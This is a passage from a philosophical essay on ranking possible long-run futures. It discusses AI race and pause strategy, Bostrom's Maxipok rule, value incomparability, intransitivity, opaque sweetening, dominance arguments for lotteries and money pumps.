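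A shared limit on AI capabilities could reduce both dangers. People would find it easier to supervise AI systems that were not too far beyond them, and no country or company could get so far ahead that the others panicked. OpenAI says it wants common rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. It also says that it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing work on its most capable models in September.

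But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. If no one checked compliance, careful developers might stop at the limit while careless ones went past it, and the policy could then make both of the worst futures more likely.

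### Should a careful company stop alone?

A related argument began in the autumn over whether AI companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander opposed making this the main strategy. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his order of preference. His first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. If both failed, he would have the careful companies go as fast as they could, build dangerous AI well before anyone else, and use the time gained to make it safer.

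Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this last plan amounts to the openly nationalist one, since in both the good guys have to accelerate so that the bad guys don't get there first. It is also the case Karnofsky foresaw, in which worries about caution lead to haste.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that leading AI companies should keep their lead, because monitoring and delays take money and time that only a company well ahead can spare. If the leaders paused, he thinks, the others would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. (Mechanize, which was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) But the LessWrong writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead, which would be too short for much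 alignment research.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests an intermediate option in which one company stops its frontier training, moves its staff to alignment and to improving existing products, and resumes training if nobody follows. This limits how far rivals can catch up and still gives them a chance to respond. The company needs to judge whether others are really following, which could be hard.

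Most of these people could agree about which future is worst and still disagree about what to do. Decker thinks a lone pause would increase the danger, while Mowshowitz thinks staying in the race increases it. They disagree about how competitors would react, and so about the size and even the sign of $x$ and $y$. Better evidence about competitors' reactions might settle more arguments than a better estimate of $A$ and $M$.

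### A ranking with only two classes

Nick Bostrom's Maxipok rule does not require ranking the worst futures. Under this rule, people who want to do the most good, impartially considered, should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This sorts all futures into two classes, so a cruel galaxy is classed with an empty one as a catastrophe, and a future settled by a mediocre treaty counts as OK along with one guided by wise reflection.

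*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) counts a nearly worthless future run by misaligned AI as a catastrophe even if the AI keeps some humans around, as people have kept giant pandas. If every case of adversarial competition is also a catastrophe, any trade in which $x$ is larger than $y$ satisfies Maxipok. If some cases are OK, whether a trade satisfies Maxipok depends on where the line between OK outcomes and catastrophes falls.

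Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this division Dichotomy. It is the claim that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or close to some very high value, and that no action can move its value anywhere else. They reject three arguments for this claim.

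An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded. This possibility is an objection to the argument that any fairly good civilisation will be drawn towards the best possible form.

Another is that value has a low upper limit, so most surviving civilisations end up near it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness seems to have no comparable limit, because a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If one happy solar system is nearly as good as a future can get, while a hell could fill $10^{22}$ star systems, even a tiny chance of the hell makes humanity's survival bad in expectation. On this view, extinction would then be better than survival, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

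The third argument is that the best use of resources is perhaps a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so a future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. Even if it is true, groups with different values may divide up space. If the groups that put resources to the best use hold 30% of them, the future could be worth about 30% of the maximum, which is in neither cluster.

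### How avoiding a catastrophe can make the future worse

To show what Maxipok leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi split an action's effect into two parts. Let $P_0$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe without the action and $K_0$ the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Let $P_1$ and $K_1$ be the same quantities with the action. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action changes expected value by

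$$(P_1 - P_0)K_0 + P_1(K_1 - K_0)$$

The first term is the existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The second is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the futures without a catastrophe better or worse.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% risk that one of them will do it this century. A strong world government would remove the risk. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the change is

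$$(1 - 0.99) \times 100 + 1 \times (95 - 100) = 1 - 5 = -4$$

Under maxipok, we should choose the world government, although it loses about 4% of the value of the future. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk above 5%.

Giving every catastrophe a value of 0 hides a second problem, which bears directly on Karnofsky's footnote. Suppose there is a 10% chance of misaligned AI, worth 0, and a 90% chance of a good future, worth 100. A policy halves the chance of misaligned AI but creates a 1% chance of cruel victors, worth −1,000. The total chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 6%, so Maxipok approves. But the expected value falls from 90 to

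$$0.94 \times 100 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = 84$$

The rule gets this case wrong because it ignores the order of futures within the bad class.

Defenders of Maxipok can reply that Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, so counterexamples don't refute it. Critics would have to show that people would do better by following another rule. A weaker form of Dichotomy might also be enough to support Maxipok, if most of the mistakes that could become permanent would destroy nearly all of a civilisation's value and so count as catastrophes.

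Maxipok may also be easier to agree on, which would help anyone negotiating a slowdown. The United States and China both want to avoid the end of the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values and institutions should last forever.

MacAskill and Assadi want people to look beyond catastrophes to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They think events this century are at least as likely to lock in some lasting set of values or institutions as to cause extinction. Many of the measures they suggest fit the caution frame, including slowing the development of advanced AI and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. They also suggest letting major treaties lapse unless governments renew them.

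An expiry clause could matter for an agreement to slow AI. Suppose the agreement cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% but leaves a few governments with permanent control of the technology, which makes the surviving futures 5% less valuable. If catastrophe is worth 0 and survival without that control is worth 100, the expected value rises only from 90 to 90.25. If an expiry date reduces the loss from 5% to 1%, the expected value rises to about 94.

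## Whether two particular futures can be incomparable

Every future in the earlier examples had a number for its value, so any two could be compared. But some pairs of futures may be incomparable. Even someone who knew everything that would happen in both might be wrong to call either one better and wrong to call them equally good.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for incomparability starts from Joseph Raz's choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The philosopher Ruth Chang adds a pay rise of ten dollars. The argument then has three premises:

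1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The clarinettist's career would be slightly better with ten dollars more in salary.
3. The clarinettist's career with the extra ten dollars is still not better than the lawyer's.

If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so adding ten dollars to the music career would make it the better one. This contradicts the third premise, so the careers are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incomparable.

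The reasoning relies on little besides transitivity, so most critics attack the premises. Ten dollars would be enough to decide between two nearly identical jobs, but it doesn't seem enough to decide between these careers because they differ in so many ways, and nobody has an exact rate for trading one kind of success against another.

Suppose two futures have the same number of people, all of whom have enough to live on. In the free future, people live however they like, but some own whole star systems and others have little. In the equal future, everyone has the same share, but people everywhere live in much the same way. Neither future seems better. Slightly nicer weather on one planet would make the free future slightly better, but still not clearly better than the equal one.

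A small model shows how this can happen. Give each future a score out of 10 for freedom, $F$, and for equality, $E$. If $w$ is the weight on freedom, its value is

$$V = wF + (1-w)E$$

Suppose the free future scores 9 for freedom and 4 for equality, and the equal future scores 4 for freedom and 9 for equality. The improved free future scores 0.1 higher than the free future on both. Suppose also that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable.

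| Weight on freedom | Free future | Improved free future | Equal future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 |

The improved free future beats the original at every weight, but whether either version ranks above or below the equal future depends on the weight. The free future would have to gain more than a full point on both scores to beat the equal future at every weight.

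### What a gap could be

Raz accepts the argument's conclusion. If the free future and the equal future are like the two careers, it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good. The ranking then has a real gap, which further thought could not fill. Raz also allows that loose language sometimes leaves a comparison unsettled, but he regards that as a separate matter.

Chang thinks the argument overlooks a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, are on a par in creativity, because neither was more creative and their work was too different for them to have been equally creative. In her 1997 thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, she argues that no two bearers of value are incomparable.

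Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. If one small difference in a single respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable, then he is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The same argument could apply to a free future and an equal one, using a series of slightly worse versions of the free future that ends with one so squalid that it is clearly worse than the equal future. Critics object that this resembles the old argument that a heap of sand is still a heap after losing one grain, which implies that a single grain is a heap.

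Two futures on a par are still incomparable in the sense used here, though Chang would call them comparable because she counts parity as a fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equally good. According to Wlodek Rabinowicz, two items are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Derek Parfit had a similar idea, imprecise equality, and insisted that the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts.

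John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks that apparent gaps are only vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with colours ranging from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple is definitely not, but for some colours in between there is no definite answer. "Better" could be vague in the same way. Each acceptable weight in the model is then one way of making the word precise. At every weight, the first future is better, the second is better, or they are equal. It is therefore definite that one of these three holds, but indefinite which one.

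If Broome is right, it is vague which of some futures is better, but no two futures are definitely incomparable. People could remove the vagueness by choosing a more exact meaning for "better", but that would be a decision about how to use the word rather than a discovery about the futures.

There could also be a single correct weight that we do not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the replies to the small-improvement argument. Because a particular future is fully specified, we would be ignorant only of how much freedom matters compared with equality. The true ranking would be complete, and a long reflection might close the gap in our knowledge of it. This is the most hopeful possibility for anyone who wants to rank futures, but it requires very different goods to have exact relative weights.

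### The collapsing principle

In his original argument, Broome goes further and tries to show that vagueness leaves no room for real incomparability. We can compare a range of free futures, from squalid to splendid, with the same equal future. Suppose that somewhere in the middle there is a zone of real incomparability, where neither future is better and they are definitely not equally good. Because "better" is vague, the zone has a blurred upper edge, where the equal future is definitely not better than the free one, but it is unsettled whether the free one is better than the equal one.

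Broome finds it puzzling that the free future has the stronger claim to be better, yet isn't definitely better. He once proposed that it must be. According to his collapsing principle, if $x$ is definitely not better than $y$, but it is not definite that $y$ is not better than $x$, then $y$ is definitely better than $x$. The principle implies that a zone of real incomparability would have sharp boundaries, and since "better" is vague, there can be no such zone.

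Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, objects that the collapsing principle is dubious and that Broome's argument therefore fails. Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true, mainly because of a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson. When choosing a holiday, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and has no other preference about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France may be better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which can be true only if France is definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

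Broome calls the example contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. But a principle with known exceptions can't prove that real gaps are impossible. The case for vagueness doesn't depend on it, however. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the view without using the principle, and Broome has a second argument. As the free future improves, its claim to be better than the equal one ought to grow stronger. In the model it does, since the slight improvement raises the share of acceptable weights that favour the free future from 50% to 55%. In a zone of real incomparability, by contrast, an improvement would seem to change nothing until the future left the zone. Broome admits that this is not conclusive either, because defenders of real gaps could account for the growing strength in some other way. (His further argument, from a sequence of choices that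 leaves someone worse off, concerns how people should act when they face a gap.)

### Whether language rules out gaps

Some philosophers think the meaning of comparative words rules out incomparability. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) defend the principle that whenever a comparative applies to two things, one of them ranks higher or they rank equally. They call this principle Comparability, and it covers every comparative, including "better", "healthier" and "funnier". It doesn't imply that a song and the number five can be ranked by blueness, because "bluer" doesn't apply to songs or numbers.

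Their evidence includes inferences that people make without hesitation, such as the inference from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better". This inference seems to hold even when one paper is better written and the other more accurate, which is the sort of case in which incomparability is supposed to arise. If the papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. People don't generally reverse a relation when they hear it negated. For example, nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

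Believers in gaps could reply that anyone who compares two papers assumes they are comparable, so the inference is safe whenever people use it. Dorr and colleagues answer that we can say Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's without assuming this. It would be bizarre to object, "Why do you assume that either is at least as good as the other?"

Like Broome, they explain apparent gaps by vagueness. People say that a man with thinning hair is not bald but not *not* bald either, meaning that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Similarly, "Neither future is better, and they aren't equal" may mean that neither is definitely better and they aren't definitely equal. They also suspect that the small-improvement argument proves too much. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. A pedant could ask whether one more term of teaching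 would really have made the first CV better than the second. The question sounds silly, but it has the same form as the small-improvement argument. Perhaps "equally good" often means only "about equally good", and the ten-dollar rise makes us switch to a stricter standard partway through the argument.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) argue in *Consequences of comparability* that comparability implies that everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences, and that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do. They accept these results but acknowledge that others may treat them as reasons to reject comparability.

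The evidence from language is good evidence about the English word "better", but weaker evidence about what should guide a choice between galaxies. We could define a relation that holds only when one future ranks above another at every acceptable weight. Dorr and colleagues would not count this as a true comparative, just as they exclude the logicians' use of "stronger than" to mean that one claim entails another but not the reverse. But whatever we call it, the relation leaves some pairs of futures unranked, and someone who has no reason to prefer one acceptable weight to another may have nothing else to guide their choice.

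### Chains of incomparable futures

A second argument for Comparability starts from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Its inferences are less close to Comparability itself than those of the first argument. Strong Monotonicity seems obvious, since a good career is surely better than one that isn't good.

Now arrange free and equal futures in a long line:

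$$x_1,\ y_1,\ x_2,\ y_2,\ \dots,\ x_n$$

Each $x$ is a free future slightly better than the previous $x$, and each $y$ is an equal future. If a small improvement can leave two futures incomparable, it should be possible to choose the equal futures so that every future in the line is incomparable with its neighbours. Suppose the line starts with a free future that is not good and ends with one that is wonderful. Then a future that is not good must stand next to a good one somewhere along the line. By Strong Monotonicity, the good one is better than its neighbour, which contradicts the assumption that the two are incomparable.

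Defenders of incomparability could say that two incomparable futures are always either both good or both not good. But weighing freedom against equality is no easier at that boundary than elsewhere. The same argument applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so two incomparable futures would have to be on the same side of those boundaries too. With enough boundaries, almost no two futures could be incomparable.

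*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson 2024) responds to these arguments and maintains that incomparability is possible. One way to resist the arguments is to reject Strong Monotonicity, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has done for "good". To see what this would involve in the model, suppose a future is good if and only if it is worth more than 6 at every acceptable weight. A modest future that scores 6.1 for both freedom and equality is good. A future that scores 9 for freedom and 3 for equality is not, because it is worth 5.4 at one end of the range and 6.6 at the other. But at the upper end it is worth more than the modest future, so the modest future is not better than it, even though only the modest future is good.

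Most people would find that result strange, which counts against real gaps. Broome's view avoids it. At any single weight, a future worth more than 6 is better than one that isn't, so Strong Monotonicity holds however we make "better" precise. The lopsided future is a borderline case of a good one. This favours vagueness only for people who are more confident of Strong Monotonicity than of the premises of the small-improvement argument.

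### When "better than" goes in a circle

Larry Temkin's challenge to transitivity threatens rankings in another way. He asks people to choose between two very long lives, one with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of terrible torture, and the other with 16 bites a month and no torture. Almost everyone chooses the second life.

Now replace the torture with pain that is slightly milder but lasts three times as long. That seems worse. Make the pain slightly milder again and triple its length again, and the result seems worse still. Twenty such steps stretch two years into about 7 billion. With enough steps, the pain shrinks to one extra mosquito bite a month for an immensely long life. If $A$ is the life with torture and $Z$ is the life with the extra bite, the judgements form a cycle:

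$$A \succ B \succ C \succ \dots \succ Z \succ A$$

Here $\succ$ means "is better than". Temkin explains the cycle by arguing that length matters most when the two pains are similar, but intensity matters most when one is torture and the other a mosquito bite. He contrasts this with the Internal Aspects View, which holds that an outcome's value depends only on its own features. Ingmar Persson argued that "better than" could fail to be transitive even on this view. In *Reply to Persson* (2014), Temkin answers that Persson's version of the view lacks much of what makes the Internal Aspects View attractive as an account of practical reasoning.

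In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield disputes the claim that comparative value leads to cycles in a ranking. If the value of a meal depends partly on what else was on the menu, the same dish chosen from two menus could count as two different items, each with its own fixed place in the order.

Jacob Nebel replied to the spectrum argument in 2018 with a variation in which every life in the series has the same pleasures, enough to outweigh the mosquito bites but not the torture. The first life, with the torture, is then not good, and the last, with the mosquito bites, is good. So somewhere in the series a life that isn't good comes just before one that is. But each step was supposed to make things worse, so the life that isn't good would have to be better than the good one. Nebel considers that impossible and concludes that at least one step doesn't make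 things worse. His reply doesn't assume transitivity, which makes it hard for Temkin to dismiss, but it does assume that a life that isn't good can't be better than a good one, which defenders of incomparability may reject.

A cycle damages a ranking more than a gap does. If the free and equal futures are incomparable but a third future is worse than both, we can still rule out the third. However many gaps a transitive ranking of a finite set of futures has, at least one future is not worse than any other. We could also fill the gaps by an arbitrary decision and get a consistent complete ranking. In a cycle of three futures, each is worse than another, so whichever one comes about, a better one was available. Adding judgements can't turn the cycle into a ranking, so someone has to withdraw one already made.

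### Whether scale closes the gaps

Long-run futures can differ greatly in size, which might make gaps in the ranking rare. In the model, the free future and the equal future are each worth between 6 and 7. If value is proportional to population, a free future with more than 7/6 as many people as the equal one (about 17% more) is better at every acceptable weight. A civilisation that fills every galaxy within reach would outnumber one confined to the Milky Way by far more than 17%.

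Carlson (2003, in Swedish) describes a milder form of incomparability that fits this case. A career as a stuntman and one as a philosopher may be incomparable only when they are about equally successful. A brilliant career in either field could still be better than a dismal one in the other. If futures are like this, most pairs chosen at random would be comparable.

But the choices people face may be between futures of similar size. If the free and equal futures each contain $10^{20}$ people, the free one needs about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ more to be better at every weight. Adding a billion billion ($10^{18}$) happy people would not be enough, so an improvement far larger than any in human history could still be too small to settle the comparison, like the ten-dollar rise.

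Size is also less decisive if value is not proportional to it. If value has a low upper limit, both civilisations might be near that limit, and the comparison would again depend on freedom and equality. There may be no fixed rate at which extra people make up for the loss of some goods, such as a living tradition of art. A difference in population can itself make two futures incomparable.

Making a future larger does not resolve incomparability if the future is good on some acceptable weights and bad on others. Suppose a civilisation contains 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and any weight on suffering from 1 to 10 is acceptable. Its value lies anywhere from 8 to −10, so it is incomparable with an empty galaxy worth 0. A civilisation a billion times larger with the same mixture is worth anywhere from 8 billion to −10 billion, so it is still incomparable with the empty galaxy.

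## What incomparability does to choices under risk

Gaps in a ranking cause more problems when people must choose between lotteries, and critics have used such choices to argue that these problems are serious enough to justify rejecting incomparability.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

In *Take the sugar* (2010), Caspar Hare introduced a puzzle that philosophers call opaque sweetening. Suppose two sealed boxes each contain a contract, one for a career as a lawyer and the other as a clarinettist, and the two careers are incomparable for you. Someone tossed a coin to decide which contract went into which box, then added a dollar to the right-hand box. You didn't see how the coin landed, and you can take either box.

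| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Lawyer | Clarinettist |
| Right box | Clarinettist + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

If you judge the boxes by the chances they give you, you should take the right-hand one. Both boxes give you an even chance of each career, and the right-hand box also gives you a dollar, so it stochastically dominates the left-hand box.

The dollar seems to matter less if you think about what the boxes contain. On heads, you are choosing between law and music plus a dollar, and the dollar is not enough to make music better. On tails, you are choosing between music and law plus a dollar, and the dollar is not enough to make law better. So you know that you would not prefer the right box if you opened both. It is hard to see why you must prefer it while they are closed, so it seems you may take either.

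Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops the puzzle into an impossibility result showing that no decision theory for people with such gaps can satisfy a few plausible conditions. According to Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Hare cautiously favours judging options by their chances. Others, including Miriam Schoenfield and Toby Handfield, think you may leave the dollar.

With long-run futures, far more than a dollar could be at stake. Suppose two treaties each have an even chance of leading to a free future or an equal one, and if one treaty would lead to the free future, the other would lead to the equal one. The second treaty would make either future slightly better than the first treaty would. In futures as large as those in the earlier example, that improvement could be a billion billion extra happy lives. Someone who thinks you may leave the dollar would also have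 to accept that the negotiators may choose the first treaty and pass up those lives.

In the earlier model of freedom and equality, an even chance of the free future or the equal one has an expected value of 6.5 at every acceptable weight. If both futures score 0.1 higher for freedom and for equality, the expected value rises to 6.6 at every weight. People who disagree about which future is better can therefore still agree about which treaty is better.

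### The case for taking the dollar

The argument for leaving the dollar relies on deferring to a better-informed version of yourself. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, show that such deference often goes wrong. If one ticket pays a dollar on heads and another pays a dollar on tails, you should be indifferent between them now, even though you will certainly not be indifferent once you know how the coin landed. Similarly, if you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet at all, your informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, yet at bad odds you should keep your money. Perhaps you should defer only when your informed self would lack a preference, but then someone needs to explain why that case is special.

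Francis and Gustafsson suggest looking at the reasons behind preferences. Suppose law pays $50,000 more and music is more fulfilling. Fulfilment favours the right box on heads and the left box on tails by the same amount, so it cancels out. Money favours the left box by $49,999 on heads and the right box by $50,001 on tails. Overall, then, money slightly favours the right box, and there is no reason on balance to choose the left.

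They also have a more formal argument. Suppose we could swap the left box's contracts, so that it held the music contract on heads and the law contract on tails, without making the box better or worse. The right box would then contain the same contract as the left box plus a dollar, however the coin landed, and would clearly be better.

Someone who believes in gaps may doubt that swapping two incomparable careers makes no difference. But swapping a career with something clearly worse, such as life in prison, doesn't involve a gap. Now consider four gambles on three equally likely events:

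| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawyer | Clarinettist | Prison |
| 2 | Prison | Clarinettist | Lawyer |
| 3 | Clarinettist | Prison | Lawyer |
| 4 | Clarinettist | Lawyer | Prison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap between prison and a career, so all four should be equally good. Gambles 1 and 4 both lead to prison in event 3 and differ only in which career goes with which of the other two events, so swapping the careers makes no difference either. This argument assumes transitivity, and it assumes that we can ignore any event in which two gambles have the same result.

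Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also recommends using stochastic dominance when some outcomes are incomparable. Believers in gaps can accept this and take the dollar, but they then have to deny that you may turn down an option if you know its outcome will be no better than the alternative's.

### Lotteries that are better for everyone

A second puzzle is harder to escape because it uses a weaker principle. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, a paper first titled *Share the Sugar*, argue against gaps from two premises:

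- **Negative Dominance:** one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
- **Personal Good:** if one lottery gives some people unambiguously better prospects than another, and gives everyone else equally good prospects, then it is better overall.

"Unambiguously better" means that the person's chances under one lottery stochastically dominate their chances under the other. Personal Good applies only if each person is equally likely to exist under both lotteries.

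Negative Dominance allows you to take the dollar in Hare's puzzle because it compares every outcome of one lottery with every outcome of the other, even if they belong to different events. On tails, the right box holds law with an extra dollar, which is better than what the left box holds on heads, law without the dollar.

Now let $a$ be a life as an artist and $b$ a life as a banker, and suppose the two are incomparable. Let $a^+$ be the artist's life with an extra $1,000 in salary, which is still incomparable with $b$. A coin toss settles the lives of two people:

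| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | $a$ | $b$ | $a^+$ | $b$ |
| Second person | $b$ | $a$ | $a^+$ | $b$ |

Lottery 1 gives each person an even chance of $a$ or $b$. Lottery 2 gives each person an even chance of $a^+$ or $b$. Lottery 2 is better for each person, so by Personal Good it is better overall.

But Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 produces either two artists with the extra salary or two bankers. The outcomes $(a, b)$ and $(a, a)$ differ only in the second person's life, so if the two lives are incomparable, the outcomes seem incomparable too. A small enough improvement doesn't make them comparable, so $(a^+, a^+)$ is also incomparable with $(a, b)$. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs. No outcome of Lottery 2 is therefore better than any outcome of Lottery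 1, and by Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1.

Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore deny that the lives are incomparable or reject one of three background assumptions, which *Share the Sugar* sets out:

- **Richness:** lotteries like these are among the things that betterness ranks.
- **Incomparability Transmission:** if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two lives are incomparable, then so are the outcomes.
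- **Small Improvements:** if an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for one person without closing either gap.

In the formal proof, only one person's life improves, so Lottery 2 produces $(a^+, a)$ on heads. Lottery 2 is then better for the first person and exactly as good for the second.

The assumption about transmission may look wrong. Surely $(a^+, a)$ is better than $(a, b)$, since it is better for the first person and not worse for the second? But a rule that ranked outcomes in this way would go in a circle. If $b^+$ is a slightly better banker's life, still incomparable with both artists' lives, then the rule would imply

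$$(a^+, b) \succ (a, a^+) \succ (b^+, a) \succ (b, b^+) \succ (a^+, b)$$

In each comparison, one person does better and the other person's two possible lives are incomparable. To avoid the cycle, the rule has to require that the better outcome be at least as good for everyone, which "not worse" doesn't guarantee when some lives are incomparable.

The argument also works for whole societies. Suppose we replace the two people with two distant galaxies and let $a$ be a free society and $b$ an equal one. Lottery 1 then always produces one free society and one equal one, while Lottery 2 produces either two equal societies or two slightly improved free ones. Nobody's prospects are worse under Lottery 2, and some people's are better. But if free and equal societies are incomparable whatever happens elsewhere, neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1.

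Tarsney and colleagues argue that if outcomes were completely ranked, incomparability between lotteries would mostly disappear as well. Personal Good, stochastic dominance, transitivity and one further assumption would then imply a complete ranking of all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. The further assumption is that, for any outcome, any large enough group of possible people could be the population of an equally good one. People who agreed on the order of all futures could then no longer treat attitudes to risk as a separate source of incomparability.

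### Which principle to give up

Egalitarians already have a reason to reject Personal Good. Suppose one lottery gives two people 1 each if a coin lands heads and 0 each if it lands tails. Another gives one of them 1.01 and the other 0, with the coin deciding which. Each person's prospects are slightly better in the second lottery, so it is better according to Personal Good, but only the first guarantees equality. Someone who values variety might similarly prefer one free galaxy and one equal galaxy to two free galaxies or two equal ones, even if no individual's prospects were better.

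Another doubt is whether a lottery can be good for anyone, since people benefit from how their lives actually go, not from how they might have gone. But these doubts have no special connection with incomparability. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney and colleagues conclude that believers in gaps would more naturally reject Negative Dominance.

Francis and Gustafsson describe a case in which Negative Dominance looks wrong. A new employee can take a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse than the fixed offer in both respects. The employee might reasonably prefer the fixed offer to the coin toss without preferring it to either of the other two packages on its own. Negative Dominance forbids this combination of preferences. Francis and Gustafsson say the principle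 reflects an "overall-ranking fetish", because it depends only on which outcomes are better overall and not on the reasons that make them better.

Which offer is better depends on the exchange rate between money and days off. The plain offer is better than the package with 55 days if a day off is worth less than $3,000, and better than the package with 5 days if a day off is worth more than about $1,333. If all rates from $1,000 to $4,000 are acceptable, the plain offer is incomparable with each package, but at every rate it is better than at least one of them.

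Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle that permits this. One lottery can be better than another only if, for every acceptable way of filling in the gaps in the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The outcomes need not be the same each time. In their puzzle, if we rank the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, the two better-paid artists are better than the mixed pair. If we rank the banker's life higher, the two bankers are better than the mixed pair. Lottery 2 can therefore be better. They conjecture that, with finitely many outcomes, the weaker principle never conflicts with the other assumptions.

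This reply works best for people like Broome, who think apparent gaps are vagueness between complete rankings. They can say it is definite that some outcome of Lottery 2 is better than some outcome of Lottery 1, and indefinite only which one. Raz can't say this, because in a real gap it is false that either life is better. Those who would leave the dollar in Hare's puzzle would also have to give up their principle if they accepted the change, because it compares the two boxes event by event and implies Negative Dominance.

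Some of these difficulties arise even for one person's preferences. Harvey Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes someone who cares about two goods and doesn't prefer either $(4, -2)$ or $(-2, 4)$ to their current holdings of $(0, 0)$. A gamble with an even chance of each gives an average gain of 1 in both goods, but Negative Dominance implies that it can't be better than keeping $(0, 0)$. Under natural constraints on such preferences, Negative Dominance conflicts with the Independence axiom, which states that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change their order.

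Lederman constructs a consistent theory for people who want to keep Negative Dominance and are willing to weaken Independence instead. But the consistency result relies on a complete ranking along each dimension, which in the two-person puzzle means a complete ranking of lives. It therefore doesn't help someone who thinks the artist's and banker's lives are themselves incomparable.

### Paying for what you could have kept

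People with gaps in their preferences may also lose out in a series of trades. Suppose someone has $a^+$, the artist's life with the extra salary. They may as well trade it for the banker's life $b$, since the two are incomparable. For the same reason, they may as well trade $b$ for $a$. They end up with the artist's life they began with, minus $1,000 a year. A civilisation could similarly replace a free constitution with an egalitarian one and later return to a slightly worse version of the free one, even though each reform was defensible at the time.

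In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson accepts that this simple pump doesn't force anyone to lose. The person could stop at $b$. And if they know both offers are coming, they should refuse the first, since accepting could leave them with something worse than $a^+$ and can't lead to anything better. Gustafsson then constructs a pump that exploits this caution.

Suppose someone holds the law contract and knows that they will receive up to four offers. Accepting any offer ends the series.

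| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawyer, minus $1 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Lawyer, minus $2 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Clarinettist | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Clarinettist, minus $1 | Lawyer |

They could refuse every offer and keep the law contract for free, but reasoning backward from the last offer shows why they might not. They might accept the last offer, because law and music minus a dollar are incomparable. Refusing offer 3 therefore looks unwise, since refusing could leave them with music minus a dollar and can't leave them with anything better than music. So they would accept offer 3 if they reached it.

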